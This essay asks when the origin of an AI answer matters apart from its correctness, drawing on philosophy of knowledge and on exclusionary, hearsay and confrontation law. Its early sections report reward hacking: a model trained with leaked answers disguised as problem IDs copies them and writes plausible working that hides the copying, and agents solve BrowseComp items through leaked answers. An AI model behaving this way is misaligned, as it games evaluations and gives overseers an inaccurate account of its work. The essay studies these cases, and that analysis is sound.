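# When the provenance of an AI answer should matter independently of its correctness

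## What could matter about an answer besides whether it is correct?

The provenance of an AI answer is how the answer came about: the data, the training, the method and the reasoning that produced it. Most people, most of the time, ignore it and ask only whether the answer is right. Courts treat evidence differently. Under the exclusionary rule a judge may keep accurate evidence out of a trial because officials broke the law to get it, and judges sometimes turn evidence away because nobody can test its source. AI models now answer questions that the people relying on them cannot easily check, so it is worth asking when an answer's history should count for or against it, separately from its correctness. (Labels that prove who made an image or a video also go by the name "provenance", but they are a different subject.)

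Two models can both give the right answer to a math problem but reach it in different ways. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built such a pair from one small language model. They trained one copy on ordinary math problems and the other on the same problems with the correct answer printed in front of each, disguised as a problem ID. Both copies learned to score well. When the researchers replaced the IDs with wrong numbers, the second copy's answers went wrong too, because it had learned to read them off the ID.

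One of the problems is to count the ways to shelve two Chinese books, two English books and three math books so that each language pair stays together and no two math books touch. The correct answer is 48. The copying model wrote a few sensible lines about placing the pairs first and fitting the math books into the gaps, arrived at 2! × 2! × 3! × 4, and gave the result as 48, although that product is 96. A teacher who marked only final answers would have given it full marks.

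Leaked answers also turn up outside such experiments. The answers to some well-known AI tests are on public websites, and *Search time Contamination*, a paper from the company Scale AI, describes how a model with a search tool can come across a question and its answer together while taking the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports a case from BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. An improved check for cheating flagged 11 problems that a group of AI agents had solved in a way the designers did not intend. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, the agents still solved eight but failed on the other three, at least on that attempt. The original results marked all 11 correct and did not distinguish those three from the rest.

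### How a model learns to copy

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to guess the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that later guesses are a little better. Further training, much of it reinforcement learning, turns the model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, as in the problem-ID experiment, where a right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0. A process reward scores the steps that lead to the result.

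Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits these "reasoning systems" with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science.

Reward hacking means earning a high training or test score by a route the designers did not intend. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists the openings for it: the program that marks the answers may have faults, the training material may give the answer away, or there may be so few possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test, that guessing can succeed. A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model copied that answer or calculated it, and copying is easier, so training can easily settle on copying. From the training scores alone, this looks like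 progress. In the paper's experiments, accuracy on the training problems climbed steeply while accuracy on separate test problems stalled or fluctuated.

### The process and the record of it

The process is the computation that led to the answer, and the record is what people can read about it afterwards. For the bookshelf problem, the process was probably reading the ID, and the record was a paragraph about gaps between books. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects what led the model to its answer, which this one did not. Wang and colleagues give a clearer example. A model correctly answered 6 when given a disguised hint and wrongly answered 5 without it. Its written reasoning in the first case looked plausible but never mentioned the hint.

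Other kinds of record have the same weakness. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4.6 on public web text up to May 2025, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and material it generated itself. A reader cannot confirm this from the model's answers. Strictly, provenance is the process that produced an answer, and a trace or a company's description is only evidence about that process.

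Grounds for trusting an AI system can come from checking its results (outcome-based assurance) or from checking how it produces them (process-based assurance). Accountants have long drawn a similar distinction, and Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "audit" for a check of outcomes, mostly after release, and "assurance" for a check of both outcomes and the process behind them, at any stage of development. They want to check both because each gives an incomplete signal. They take it as widely accepted that process shapes results, and do not try to show that a better process causes better results.

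A check on results can also reveal the process behind them. The researchers found out about the process by swapping the problem ID for a wrong number and checking the results.

### The case for ignoring the source

Suppose someone knows that 48 is right, needs the number once, and will never use the model again. It is hard to say what this person would gain from learning that the model calculated it.

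Philosophers have debated a similar question since Plato. In the *Meno* (available in translation from the Perseus Digital Library), Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never been there but has the right opinion about the way. Both are equally good guides, so Meno wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more. Socrates answers that true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone tied them down, and that reasoning is what keeps true opinions in place. *The Value of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a road that at first seems to go in the wrong direction, where a traveler who knows the way is less likely to lose confidence. This is a reason to want an opinion that lasts, but it no longer applies once the traveler has arrived.

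The modern version of the puzzle uses coffee. Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, points out that a good espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine and no worse for having come from an unreliable one. Zagzebski's main target was reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process. If reliability is good only because it tends to deliver truth, then it has nothing left to add to a belief that is already true. Another philosopher, Jonathan Kvanvig, compares a beautiful work of art, which gains nothing from also being likely to be beautiful. The name for the difficulty is the swamping problem, because the value of truth swamps the value of reliability. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set the argument out like this:

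1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
2. If a belief is true, the fact that a reliable process produced it does not raise its value.
3. So knowledge is worth no more than a true belief from an unreliable process.

The argument depends mainly on the second line, which assumes veritism, the view that getting true beliefs is all that matters in inquiry.

Zagzebski's own solution is to treat believing as more like an act than like a cup of coffee. On this view, a person deserves credit for reaching the truth out of a love of truth. Whatever its merits for people, this idea helps little with AI answers. An answer on a screen is a product separate from the machine, and Zagzebski grants that the source adds no value to such a product. A student who wants to learn how to count arrangements will also want the working, but for that student the working is part of the answer.

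Goldman and Olsson have a reply that carries over better. They imagine a driver on the way to Larissa with two forks ahead and a navigation system that gives the correct turn at the first. If the system is reliable, the driver can expect the correct turn at the second fork too. If the first answer was luck, the driver can't. Write F for "further true beliefs of the same kind", and the claim is

P(F | true belief from a reliable process) > P(F | true belief from an unreliable process).

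The inequality depends on four conditions that must normally hold: (1) similar problems come up again, (2) the method is still available, (3) people tend to reuse a method that gave them no trouble, and (4) a method that is reliable in one case is reliable in similar cases. Someone who uses the same AI model at work every day probably meets all four, but a developer who swaps in a new version can undermine the second and fourth without the user noticing.

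The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that inquirers attach no value now to true beliefs they may get later. Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, answers with an example. A traveler has three junctions ahead, and a local guide offers to come along. A friend mentions that the guide is right about the first junction only by luck. The traveler would surely hesitate to accept the offer, and Levi's view makes that hesitation hard to explain.

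Still, Olsson concedes that the true belief itself becomes no more valuable. The extra value lies in the sign that more true beliefs will follow, much as a good result on a medical test is welcome although it does not cause good health. One objector noted that a reliable source that gives one false answer is still likely to give true answers later, so the prospect of later true answers seems to have little to do with whether the first was true. Olsson responds that a mistake makes people less likely to return to the source, and that a true belief has value of its own in any case. Both points are fair, but they still place the extra value in the source and its future use. *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value* (Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues, 2023) later examined the circumstances in which the four conditions fail, and accepted that knowledge has no extra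 value of this kind in those circumstances.

In *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*, Goldberg appeals to the modal properties of reliably formed beliefs (roughly, facts about how things could have gone otherwise) rather than to future probabilities. The wrong-ID test measures something similar. But a person who already knows that 48 is right, and has finished using the model, has no obvious use for that information.

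### Where the case stops applying

The argument for ignoring an answer's source is good if someone knows the answer is correct, nothing later depends on how anyone responds to it, and truth is all that counts. If any of these conditions fails, provenance can matter.

Usually nobody knows that the answer is correct. Philosophers can stipulate that a belief is true, but people mostly ask a model a question because they don't know the answer. The source is then evidence of whether the answer is correct. Suppose one system gets 2 percent of a stated set of cases wrong and another gets 30 percent wrong. Before any checking, an answer from the first system deserves much more confidence, provided the new question resembles those cases. An independent check, which is a test that does not rely on trusting whoever or whatever produced the answer, can remove this difference in confidence. If a flawless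 check passes both answers, they are equally good and the swamping argument applies in full. Few real checks are flawless, so some of the difference tends to remain.

The response to an answer can also affect later answers. Goldman and Olsson's navigation system is the same at the second fork as at the first, whatever the driver thinks of its advice, but a model in training is changed by the response to its answer. Rewarding the copied 48 makes copying more likely on the next problem, even when everyone involved is certain that 48 is correct. Responses outside the laboratory can have this effect too, since developers such as Anthropic train partly on data from consenting users. Courts reason in a similar way when they exclude evidence to discourage future unlawful searches, even when the judge has no doubt that the evidence is accurate.

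Finally, getting the answer may have wronged someone, though this consideration has force only if veritism is false. Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly because its training data included patient records that somebody took without permission. Even if the reader knows the answer is right and nobody ever uses the model again, the patients still have a complaint. People do value things for their history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Princess Diana's dress, which is worth more than an exact replica because it was hers, and presumably a history can also lower a thing's worth. But this example does not settle much about the patients. Their complaint is primarily against whoever took the records, and a further argument is needed to show that a reader who uses the correct answer also wrongs them.

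## Why do courts exclude evidence that is accurate?

English judges once thought that how evidence was obtained was not their concern. In 1861 a defendant objected to a letter because the prosecution had discovered it only through an inadmissible statement. Mr. Justice Crompton replied that even a stolen letter would be admissible. Lord Hoffmann recalled this remark in the House of Lords' *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005), a case about torture, and added that the law had since changed.

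Admissibility is about whether a court may consider a piece of evidence at all, which is decided before how much weight it deserves. A judge who merely doubts a witness can let the jury listen and decide, so excluding evidence altogether needs a further reason. One way to find that reason is to suppose the evidence were proven accurate. If the court would then admit it, the rule that excluded it is probably there to prevent mistakes, but if the court would still refuse, the rule must also serve another purpose.

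### Unlawful searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures but does not specify what to do with the evidence they produce. The Supreme Court supplied a rule in *Weeks v. United States* (1914). A federal marshal had taken private papers from Weeks's home without a warrant, and prosecutors used them to convict him of sending lottery tickets through the mail. The Court ruled that the government should have returned the papers and that the trial court should not have used them, but not because it doubted what they showed.

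*Weeks* bound only the federal courts. States could still use illegally seized evidence until *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), in which police had forced their way into a Cleveland woman's house and found obscene books. *Mapp* extended the exclusionary rule to criminal trials in every state.

The reason for the rule was less settled. The political scientist Ruth Grant, in *The Exclusionary Rule and the Meaning of Separation of Powers*, finds two ideas in *Weeks*. One is that defendants have a right not to be convicted on unconstitutionally seized evidence, so a trial court that uses such evidence itself violates the Constitution. The other is that courts must give the Fourth Amendment some practical effect, since a right that officials can ignore without consequence gives little protection. *Mapp* mixed these with deterrence, the idea that police will search illegally less often if they gain nothing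 by it.

Deterrence gradually replaced the other reasons for excluding evidence. In *United States v. Calandra* (1974), the Court allowed a grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, to question a witness on the basis of illegally seized evidence. The Court described the exclusionary rule as a remedy meant to deter future illegal searches, not a personal right of the person searched, and concluded that extending it to grand juries would add too little deterrence to justify doing so.

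If deterrence is the only reason to exclude evidence, then exclusion makes sense only where it deters enough misconduct to justify losing accurate evidence. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), officers had reasonably relied on a warrant that was later found invalid. The Court admitted the evidence because it saw no point in trying to deter officers who thought they were obeying the law. *Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this reasoning to a mistake by the police themselves. An officer in Alabama arrested Bennie Herring on a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn months earlier but left in its computer records, and then found drugs and a gun. The Court held, five to four, that such isolated carelessness was not blameworthy enough to justify exclusion.

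The US Supreme Court's *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006) shows how the weighing works. Police with a valid warrant announced themselves at Booker Hudson's house, waited perhaps three to five seconds and went in. They found cocaine in his pocket and a loaded gun in his chair. Everyone agreed that the police should have waited longer, but the Court allowed the evidence. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the duty to knock and wait protects people from violence, doors from damage and residents from meeting the police undressed, but has never protected an interest in hiding things that a warrant describes. He added that police gain little by ignoring the duty, so there is little to deter, and he called suppression of the evidence a last resort.

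Justice Breyer and three colleagues dissented. They thought the decision removed the strongest legal incentive to knock, and they pointed out that the harms Scalia listed arise whenever a court excludes evidence. A related criticism, in a FindLaw commentary, is that in such cases the Court weighs the total harm from having an exclusionary rule against the benefit of applying it to one category of cases. That does look like a mismatch, since the Court should count only the convictions lost over failures to knock. Justice Kennedy voted for the result but, according to EBSCO's *Hudson v. Michigan*, wanted the ruling read narrowly. The core of the exclusionary rule survived, as the Harvard Law Review's comment *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006) notes, although the rule had many exceptions by then.

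### Privilege

Courts exclude some accurate evidence even though nobody did anything wrong to get it. Suppose a client tells a lawyer where the stolen money is. The lawyer's testimony would be excellent evidence, but the client can block it by invoking lawyer-client privilege. The usual reason is that people would stop being frank with lawyers who might later have to testify, and would then get worse advice. Many legal systems protect some conversations between spouses, or between doctors and patients, for similar reasons.

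Like deterrence, this argument concerns future behavior. The court gives up a useful fact so that other clients will speak freely to their lawyers. Proving that the client told the lawyer the truth would make no difference, because the privilege is meant to encourage candid and accurate statements.

### Torture

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Parliament allowed the British government to detain, without trial, foreign nationals it suspected of terrorism. They could appeal to a special commission, which could hear evidence that an ordinary court would refuse. Ten men challenged the use of statements that foreign officials might have obtained by torture without British involvement. A majority of the Court of Appeal thought that torture affected only the weight of such statements. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that torture made them inadmissible.

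Courts exclude statements obtained by torture partly because they are unreliable. Lord Bingham showed that this could not be the only reason by citing *R v Warickshall* (1783). The defendant in that case had made an involuntary confession to receiving stolen goods, and the goods were then found under her bed. The discovery was strong evidence that the confession was true, but the court still excluded the confession and admitted only the goods.

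Lord Hoffmann asked whether courts refuse torture evidence to discipline officials or to protect their own integrity. An English court can hardly hope to discipline foreign torturers, who would probably not care what it did with their work, so if discipline were the purpose, it would have no reason to refuse their evidence. Hoffmann concluded that the purpose was integrity, because a court dishonors itself by relying on torture, whoever committed it. The case helps separate deterrence from integrity, which usually support the same result. Deterrence may still be part of the reason for refusing such evidence, however. Bingham thought a wish to make torture less useful was one reason for the ban on torture evidence in the UN Convention against Torture, which more than 140 countries had joined. If all of them refused it, they might together deter torture in a way that one court could not.

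Officials could still act on the information. Lord Nicholls wrote that it would be ludicrous for police to leave a ticking bomb in place because they had learned of it through torture. Police could also consider such information when deciding whether to arrest someone. The same statement could properly be used to support a search but not a conviction, because these police actions are urgent and mostly short-lived, whereas a court decides guilt permanently.

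The judges disagreed about what to do when nobody could establish how a statement had been obtained. The majority would exclude it only if an inquiry showed that torture was more likely than not, so a statement of unknown origin would usually be admitted. Bingham compared this test to blindfolding a man and then demanding that he see, because detainees might not know what the statement said or who had made it. He would exclude a statement if there was a plausible reason for suspicion and the commission could not rule out a real risk of torture.

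The European Court of Human Rights faced a harder case in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). German police had arrested a man for kidnapping a boy, and an officer threatened him with severe pain unless he said where the boy was. He told them, and they found the boy's body, along with tire tracks from the man's car. The trial court refused to use anything he had said because of the threat, but it admitted the body and the tracks. The man then confessed again at his trial.

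The European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman treatment without exception. Before *Gäfgen*, the Court had held that a trial is unfair if it uses a statement obtained by either, or physical evidence obtained by torture, however strong that evidence is. In *Gäfgen* it classed the threat as inhuman treatment short of torture and held that physical evidence obtained through such treatment should normally be excluded too. But it found that the evidence had not affected the conviction or the sentence, because the trial court had relied on the new confession and used the physical evidence only to check it. The Court concluded that the causal chain between the threat and the verdict was broken and held, by eleven votes to six, that the trial had been fair.

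The six dissenters wanted a simple rule that any use of such evidence makes a trial unfair. Oette, in *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights*, also criticizes the causal argument and suspects that the judges wanted to avoid antagonizing Germany. The defendant had said that once the court admitted the body as evidence, he had little choice but to confess. The Court replied that he had claimed to be confessing out of remorse, and that his confession proved he had intended to kill, which the body could not prove. This answer is reasonable, but it requires judges to guess what a defendant would have done if the evidence had been excluded.

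### Does a court share in what the police did?

Much of the disagreement over unlawful searches is about how closely a court is connected to the police. In a 1974 law review article, Thomas Schrock and Robert Welsh described two views, which Grant builds on. On the "fragmentary" model, the search and the trial are separate. The police may have invaded someone's privacy, but that wrong was complete when they left the house. The court's job is to hold a fair trial, and accurate evidence does not make a trial unfair. On the "unitary" model, the search, charge, trial and sentence are parts of one course of government action against one person, so a court that uses the evidence completes the action the police began with the search.

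John Henry Wigmore, the leading American evidence scholar of the early twentieth century, took the fragmentary view to its conclusion. He would admit the evidence, convict the criminal and punish the officer in a separate case. Grant thinks this position is at least consistent. Deterrence seems muddled to her by comparison, because its supporters agree with Wigmore that the court does no wrong by admitting the evidence, yet want the court to exclude it to influence another branch of government. It is unclear where the court gets the authority to do that. It also seems odd to respond to the violation of one person's privacy by protecting other people in future.

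Grant also finds the integrity argument unstable. Its supporters accept that the court would take part in a wrong, but worry mainly about how this would taint the court. She argues that if admitting the evidence is wrong, it wrongs the defendant, who then has a right to have it excluded. This third justification, vindication of the right, is the only one she thinks follows from the unitary model. She defends that model with James Madison's idea that each branch of government needs some control over the others. Just as the president can veto a bill, a court can refuse to complete a prosecution that the police have conducted unlawfully.

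Grant makes a good case against deterrence as the sole basis for exclusion. Her argument against integrity is weaker, because the unitary model depends on the police and the court belonging to the same government. That model cannot easily explain why a British court should refuse evidence obtained by a foreign torturer, while Hoffmann's appeal to integrity can. Wigmore's defenders could also reply that ordering officials to pay damages is another way for one branch of government to check another.

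The dispute has a counterpart in AI. A company that takes patients' records without permission, trains a model on them and sells the model's answers resembles the single government in the unitary model. A stranger who asks the model one question is much further removed from the taking of the records than a trial court is from a police search.

### Fruit of the poisonous tree

Unlawful conduct often leads to evidence indirectly. Police may search a desk illegally, find a key and use it to open a locker full of stolen goods. American courts call the goods "fruit of the poisonous tree" and generally exclude them along with the key. The principle dates from *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), where federal officials had seized a company's papers unlawfully, returned the originals and then used what they had learned to demand them again. The Supreme Court refused to let the government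 benefit indirectly from the search. English courts are more willing to admit such evidence, as they did with the goods found under Warickshall's bed. Lord Hoffmann was prepared to admit a bomb found through torture if the discovery was compelling and independent enough, but not the tortured person's words.

The American doctrine has four main limits. The first applies when the evidence has an independent source. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents broke into a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana and left without touching them. They then obtained a warrant without mentioning what they had seen, and came back. The Court held that the marijuana was admissible if the agents would have sought the warrant anyway, because the lawful search would then not have depended on the break-in.

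Inevitable discovery covers evidence that the police found unlawfully but would have found anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective persuaded a murder suspect to reveal where a girl's body lay, in violation of his right to a lawyer, while some 200 volunteers were searching nearby. The Court admitted the evidence of the body because the searchers would have found it. It reasoned that exclusion should put the police in the same position they would have been in without the violation, not a worse one. In *Gäfgen*, the German government similarly suggested that the boy's body would have been found sooner or later, which is a much looser claim than one about searchers already on their way.

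Courts can also admit evidence when its causal link to the misconduct is too weak to matter, which lawyers call attenuation. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), federal agents had unlawfully arrested Wong Sun in a drug investigation. Several days after his release, he returned voluntarily and made a statement. The Court admitted it because his decision to return weakened the link between the arrest and the statement. Judges usually consider how much time passed, what happened in between and how flagrant the misconduct was.

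In *Leon*, the illegal search led directly to the evidence, and nobody claimed that the police would have found it some other way. The Court admitted it under a good-faith exception because the officers had behaved reasonably. This makes sense if exclusion is meant to deter police misconduct, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that exclusion is a personal right, because the search invades the resident's privacy just as much when the officer makes an honest mistake.

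### Evidence that nobody can test

Other rules exclude evidence because the court cannot determine how reliable it is. The best known is the rule against hearsay, a statement someone made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Suppose a neighbor testifies, "Ann told me the blue car ran the red light." Ann may not have seen the light clearly (perception), may have mixed up the cars by the time she spoke (memory), may have been lying (sincerity), or may have meant something different from what the neighbor understood (narration). If Ann were in court, a lawyer could ask her about each possibility, but questioning the neighbor would reveal little about any of them.

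Wigmore called cross-examination the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering truth, though he accepted that it can mislead, as the Cato Institute's *Confrontation Clause Re-Rooted Transformed* notes. Cross-examination requires someone to question, so hearsay law fits AI systems badly. An AI process cannot be cross-examined, as Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

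Hearsay law has many exceptions, and most apply where circumstances reduce one or more of the four dangers. One exception covers a company's routine records, because clerks usually write them soon after the event and the business depends on their accuracy. Something Ann shouted at the moment of the crash would probably qualify too, since she had no time to forget what happened or make something up. Evidence of reliability can therefore partly make up for the defect, but usually only if the statement belongs to a recognized class.

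Physical objects raise a simpler question. Before a jury considers a bag of white powder, the prosecution must give it some reason to believe that this is the bag the police took from the defendant. This is authentication. For things that look alike or are easy to alter, it often relies on a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held the item from its seizure to the trial. The purpose is to show that nobody swapped or changed the bag, and other convincing proof of that will generally do. Judges often admit an item despite a small gap in the record and leave the jury to decide how much the gap matters. (Courts can also be wary of purely statistical proof, but for different reasons.)

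### Why proof of reliability was not enough in *Crawford*

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. From 1980, under *Ohio v. Roberts*, American courts could admit a missing witness's statement if it fell within a well-established hearsay exception or the judge found it trustworthy for some other reason. *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) ended this practice for statements that resemble testimony, such as answers to police questioning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Confrontation Clause Reshaped*, the prosecution can now use such statements, however reliable they seem, only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine the witness.

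Michael Crawford stabbed a man named Lee and claimed self-defense. His wife Sylvia saw at least part of the fight and gave the police a recorded statement that arguably undermined his claim. The marital privilege kept her from testifying, so the prosecution played the recording. The trial judge found the statement reliable, partly because she was an eyewitness and the police who questioned her were neutral. An appeals court weighed nine factors and found it unreliable. The state's highest court then found it reliable because it matched Michael's own account.

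The Supreme Court reversed the state court's decision. Justice Scalia's opinion is reproduced by the West Virginia Judiciary (2024). In it, he accepts that confrontation is meant to make evidence reliable, but describes it as a procedural guarantee that requires reliability to "be assessed in a particular manner," by cross-examination. A judge's own view that a statement is reliable cannot replace cross-examination. Scalia compares skipping confrontation because testimony is obviously reliable to skipping a jury trial because the defendant is obviously guilty.

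The argument is partly historical. At Sir Walter Raleigh's treason trial in 1603, prosecutors read out the accusations of his alleged accomplice, Lord Cobham, and the judges refused Raleigh's demand to face him. The prosecutors had reasons to call the accusations reliable, for example that Cobham had incriminated himself and that nobody had promised him a pardon. Scalia thought the problem was that Raleigh could not question Cobham, and that weighing such reasons more carefully would not have solved it.

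The other part of the argument is that, in practice, judges found signs of reliability in opposite facts. One court trusted a statement because it was detailed, and another because the damaging part was fleeting. One was reassured that the witness was in custody, another that the witness was not. The Colorado Supreme Court considered one statement more reliable because it was made immediately after the events, and another because two years had passed. A study that Scalia cites found that appeals courts admitted accomplices' statements to the authorities in 25 of 70 cases, even after four justices had said such statements were highly unlikely to pass the reliability test.

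This seems to me too strong a pattern to put down to a few careless judges.

Someone who already believes a statement can take almost any feature of it as a sign of reliability. A reader who already believes the copying model's answer to the bookshelf problem could take its tidy working the same way.

*Crawford* does not cover casual remarks to a friend, and a defendant who wrongfully keeps a witness from testifying loses the right to object. But the Court has applied it to scientific evidence. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors offered sworn certificates stating that a substance was cocaine, and the Court held that the defendant was entitled to question the analysts who had tested it. The state argued that neutral scientific testing differed from ordinary testimony. The majority answered that analysts can be careless, badly trained or dishonest, and that cross-examination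 helps to reveal this.

*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) dealt with a way around that ruling. The analyst who had tested some suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so a colleague studied the analyst's notes and gave an "independent" opinion at trial. The colleague could not answer questions about what the analyst had actually done. The Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and those statements support it only if they are true, the jury is hearing them as evidence of their truth. The right applies only if the statements are also testimonial, and the Court left the state court to decide whether the notes were.

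### Weighing instead of excluding by rule

Other countries give judges more room to weigh the circumstances. In Canada, a court must exclude unconstitutionally obtained evidence if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's test in *R v Grant* (2009), judges consider how serious the official misconduct was, how much it affected the accused person's protected interests, and society's interest in deciding the case on its merits, which includes the reliability of the evidence. In *Grant*, Toronto police had unlawfully detained a young man on the street and questioned him until he said he had a gun, and the Court admitted the gun as evidence. In *R v Harrison*, decided the same day, police had found 35 kilograms of cocaine through an unlawful traffic stop and search. The cocaine was equally reliable evidence, but the Court excluded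 it because the misconduct was much more serious.

In England, section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets a judge exclude prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings too unfair. The judge takes into account how the police obtained the evidence, but an unlawful search does not automatically lead to exclusion. Section 76 is stricter about confessions. If the defense claims that a confession resulted from oppression, the judge must exclude it, even if it may be true, unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that it did not.

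Germany's code of criminal procedure bans statements obtained by methods such as ill-treatment, even if the accused agrees to let the court use them. For many other violations, German courts weigh the seriousness of the breach against the interest in prosecuting the crime. They are also more willing than American courts to use evidence found indirectly through a violation, as the trial court in *Gäfgen* did.

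Weighing lets courts avoid freeing a dangerous person over a trivial error. Its weakness is the one Scalia found in the *Roberts* test. Judges can reach opposite results from similar facts, and the pressure to admit evidence is greatest when the crime is worst. American law also uses weighing, but since *Calandra* the Supreme Court has mostly done it when deciding which categories of cases the exclusionary rule should cover. Lower courts then apply the result.

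### The guilty go free

The main objection to excluding accurate evidence is that it helps guilty people and hides the truth from the court. Wigmore thought it absurd to punish a police officer indirectly by letting a criminal escape. Exclusion also does nothing directly for innocent people whom the police search illegally, since the police find no evidence to exclude.

One reply is that much of this loss comes from the Fourth Amendment itself. If the police had obeyed it and stayed out of the house, they would often have found nothing, and the guilty person would still have gone free. Grant adds that courts should weigh privacy against crime control when they decide which searches are unreasonable, and that weighing them again after a violation counts the need for convictions twice. This reply is weaker where the police could easily have acted lawfully. In *Hudson*, they already had a warrant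 and needed only to wait a few more seconds at the door.

Another reply is that the alternatives to exclusion may be weak. Wigmore's plan requires somebody to punish the officer. In *Gäfgen*, German courts convicted two police officers over the threat but gave them only modest, suspended fines, which the European Court of Human Rights called almost token. One of the officers later headed a police department. Whether exclusion does more to change police behavior is an empirical question, and Grant doubts that research can settle it.

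Some judges hold that finding the truth does not justify every means. In 1846 Vice-Chancellor Knight Bruce wrote that truth, like other good things, "may be loved unwisely" and "may cost too much." This argument is persuasive for evidence obtained by torture, but much less so for evidence obtained through a withdrawn warrant that a clerk forgot to delete.

The objection takes a different form against hearsay rules and the right of confrontation, because their defenders expect them to help courts find the truth. Both can still exclude accurate evidence, for instance when an honest witness dies before anyone can cross-examine her. Defenders accept such losses because they expect these protections to prevent more errors than they cause overall. Whether they do is uncertain, and many countries let judges hear such statements and decide how much weight to give them.

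The table sets out what proof of accuracy would change under each doctrine.

| Doctrine | Main reason for exclusion | Would proof of accuracy cure the defect? |
|---|---|---|
| US exclusionary rule | Deterring unlawful searches; on older or rival views, judicial integrity or the defendant's right | No |
| Privilege | Protecting frank conversation | No |
| Statements obtained by torture | Integrity of the court, fairness, unreliability, discouraging torture | No |
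| Canada's *R v Grant* test and England's section 78 | Repute of the justice system (Canada); fairness of the proceedings (England) | Not by itself, though it can favor admission |
| Hearsay | Nobody can question the speaker | Partly, usually through a recognized exception |
| Authentication and chain of custody | The item may not be what it seems | Largely, if the proof shows that the item is genuine and unaltered |
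| Right to confront witnesses | The accused must be able to test testimony by cross-examination | No; the accused must have had a chance to cross-examine, with narrow exceptions |

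## Does excluding accurate evidence change how evidence is gathered?

Deterrence is the one justification for exclusion that depends on how police behave. A judge can protect the court's integrity just by excluding a bag of heroin found in an illegal search, but the ruling deters such searches only if some officer later acts differently.

### A small model of deterrence

Suppose an officer suspects that a man is carrying drugs. The officer can follow the rules or take a shortcut, such as going through the man's pockets without legal grounds. Following the rules produces usable evidence with probability q. The shortcut finds evidence with a higher probability, r, but a court then suppresses it (keeps it out of the trial) with probability d. If the officer cares only about evidence that a court will use, the shortcut pays when

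r(1 − d) > q.

Suppose an officer finds evidence with probability q by following the rules and r by taking a shortcut, and courts suppress a share d of what the shortcut finds. Exclusion deters the shortcut only if d is greater than 1 − q/r. With q = 0.2 and r = 0.6, the threshold is two thirds. If courts suppress half of what the shortcut finds, it still yields usable evidence 30 percent of the time, against 20 percent for following the rules. If they suppress three quarters, it yields usable evidence only 15 percent of the time, and the officer does better by following the rules.

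Two thirds is hard to reach because suppression takes several steps. The defendant has to contest the search, and the judge has to find out what happened and be willing to let the prosecution fail over it. If each of these three steps has an 80 percent chance of happening, d is only about 0.51. Most defendants never get that far. Oaks (1970) pointed out in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* that a large majority plead guilty, sometimes in return for a lighter sentence that reflects the doubtful search.

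The model also leaves out any penalty for the officer. Suppose each suppression led to a penalty, such as a missed promotion, that was two thirds as large as the benefit of a usable find. The threshold would then fall from two thirds to two fifths. But Oaks looked hard and found no police agency that punished individual officers when courts suppressed their evidence.

Some officers also care about things other than convictions. They may want to get a gun off the street, return stolen goods or make an arrest. If a suppressed find is still worth half as much to the officer as a usable one, the shortcut is worth at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and even guaranteed suppression will not deter the officer from taking it.

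### Suppression in Chicago

Oaks examined 12 days of records from two Chicago court branches in 1969. Judges suppressed the evidence against 45 percent of gambling defendants, 33 percent of narcotics defendants and 24 percent of people charged with carrying a concealed weapon, and all of those defendants went free. Law students who studied similar cases from 1950 found that 76 percent of gambling defendants went free this way. Illinois had adopted its own exclusionary rule long before 1950, so the police had plenty of time to adjust.

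The 1950 gambling figure, 76 percent, is a share of all gambling defendants, including any whom the police had searched lawfully. So if judges suppressed only evidence from unlawful searches, the model's d for those searches was at least 0.76. That is above the threshold in the example, yet the raids went on. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody knows the real q and r for gambling raids. The students thought the police were using raids as harassment, and a raid can harass a gambling house whether or not a court convicts anybody.

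Spiotto (1973), in *Search and Seizure*, also examined motions to suppress in Chicago and concluded that the rule had little effect on how police collected evidence. Neither study could count the searches that the rule prevented, since a search that never happens leaves no court file, and Oaks accepted this. His figures showed that many illegal searches still took place, but the rule could also have stopped many others.

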